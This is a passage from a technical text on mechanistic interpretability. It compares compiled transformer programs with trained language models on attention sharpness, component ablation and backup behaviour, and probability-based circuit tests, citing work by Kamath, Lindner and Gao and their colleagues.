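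Gradient methods that fail on compiled attention heads could work well on trained heads if those are softer, because softer heads may not have the near-zero gradients of compiled ones. For example, if the best key's score is only 2 higher than that of a single rival, its share of the attention is $p = 1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88 per cent. A small change in the lead then changes this share at a rate of $p(1-p)$, about 0.1.

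The sharpness of a head's attention matters much less for tracing where a query or key comes from, because the score before softmax is a sum over the same pairs of features whether the attention is sharp or soft.

### Removing a component

Deleting MLP 2 from the compiled reversal model makes it fail, because nothing else computes the address. Language models can partly recover from such damage. Kamath and colleagues tested a simpler version of the aunt prompt, in which the model repeats the name "Sally". They weakened the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts only when they did this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, weakening the features in less than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that when an earlier head stops attending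 to the name, later heads normally compensate by attending to it, though they have not studied this in detail.

Removing an MLP layer from a trained language model may leave the answer unchanged even if the layer normally contributes to it, because another component may compensate for the loss. This makes negative results harder to interpret than in a compiled model, where the same result means that the layer doesn't matter for that input. Measuring the attention score itself, or freezing the other heads as Kamath and colleagues did, reduces the problem.

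The small programs are most misleading about backup behaviour, in which other components take over when one is deleted. Neither of the more realistic substitutes for compiled models reproduces this behaviour well. Deleting the small string-closing circuit and others like it severely damaged the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, which suggests that little else could take over. InterpBench's training method penalises any component outside the program that affects the answer. This makes the benchmark's answer key reliable, but it also removes the backup behaviour that a tool would have to cope with in a language model.

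### One answer or a probability distribution

According to Lindner and colleagues, circuits in real models often consist of components that make some tokens more likely and others less likely, which RASP cannot express. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention using rules that have this kind of effect. A rule might apply when one feature appears somewhere before another, and its weight determines how much it raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature.

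For MLP-to-attention dependencies, having a program output a single answer instead of probabilities is a mostly harmless simplification. A head's query and key are complete before the model turns its final vector into probabilities, and D-RASP shows that a readable program can end in a softmax. But the simplification makes tests look cleaner than they are, because a swap in a compiled model either changes the answer or doesn't, while a researcher working on a language model has to decide how large a change counts. Gao and colleagues accepted a circuit once its average loss fell to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token if they measured loss in nats, the usual unit.

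They also used probabilities to test whether a sparse circuit can explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with linear maps that translate changes in the sparse model's activations into changes in the dense model's. On a double-quoted string, they changed the activation of the sparse model's quote type classifier to what it would be for a single-quoted string, then translated that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The classifier is the attention head's value in the original circuit, so this experiment supports the part of the explanation about the value. Altering the quote detector in the same way and recording where the dense model's heads attend would test the part about the key.
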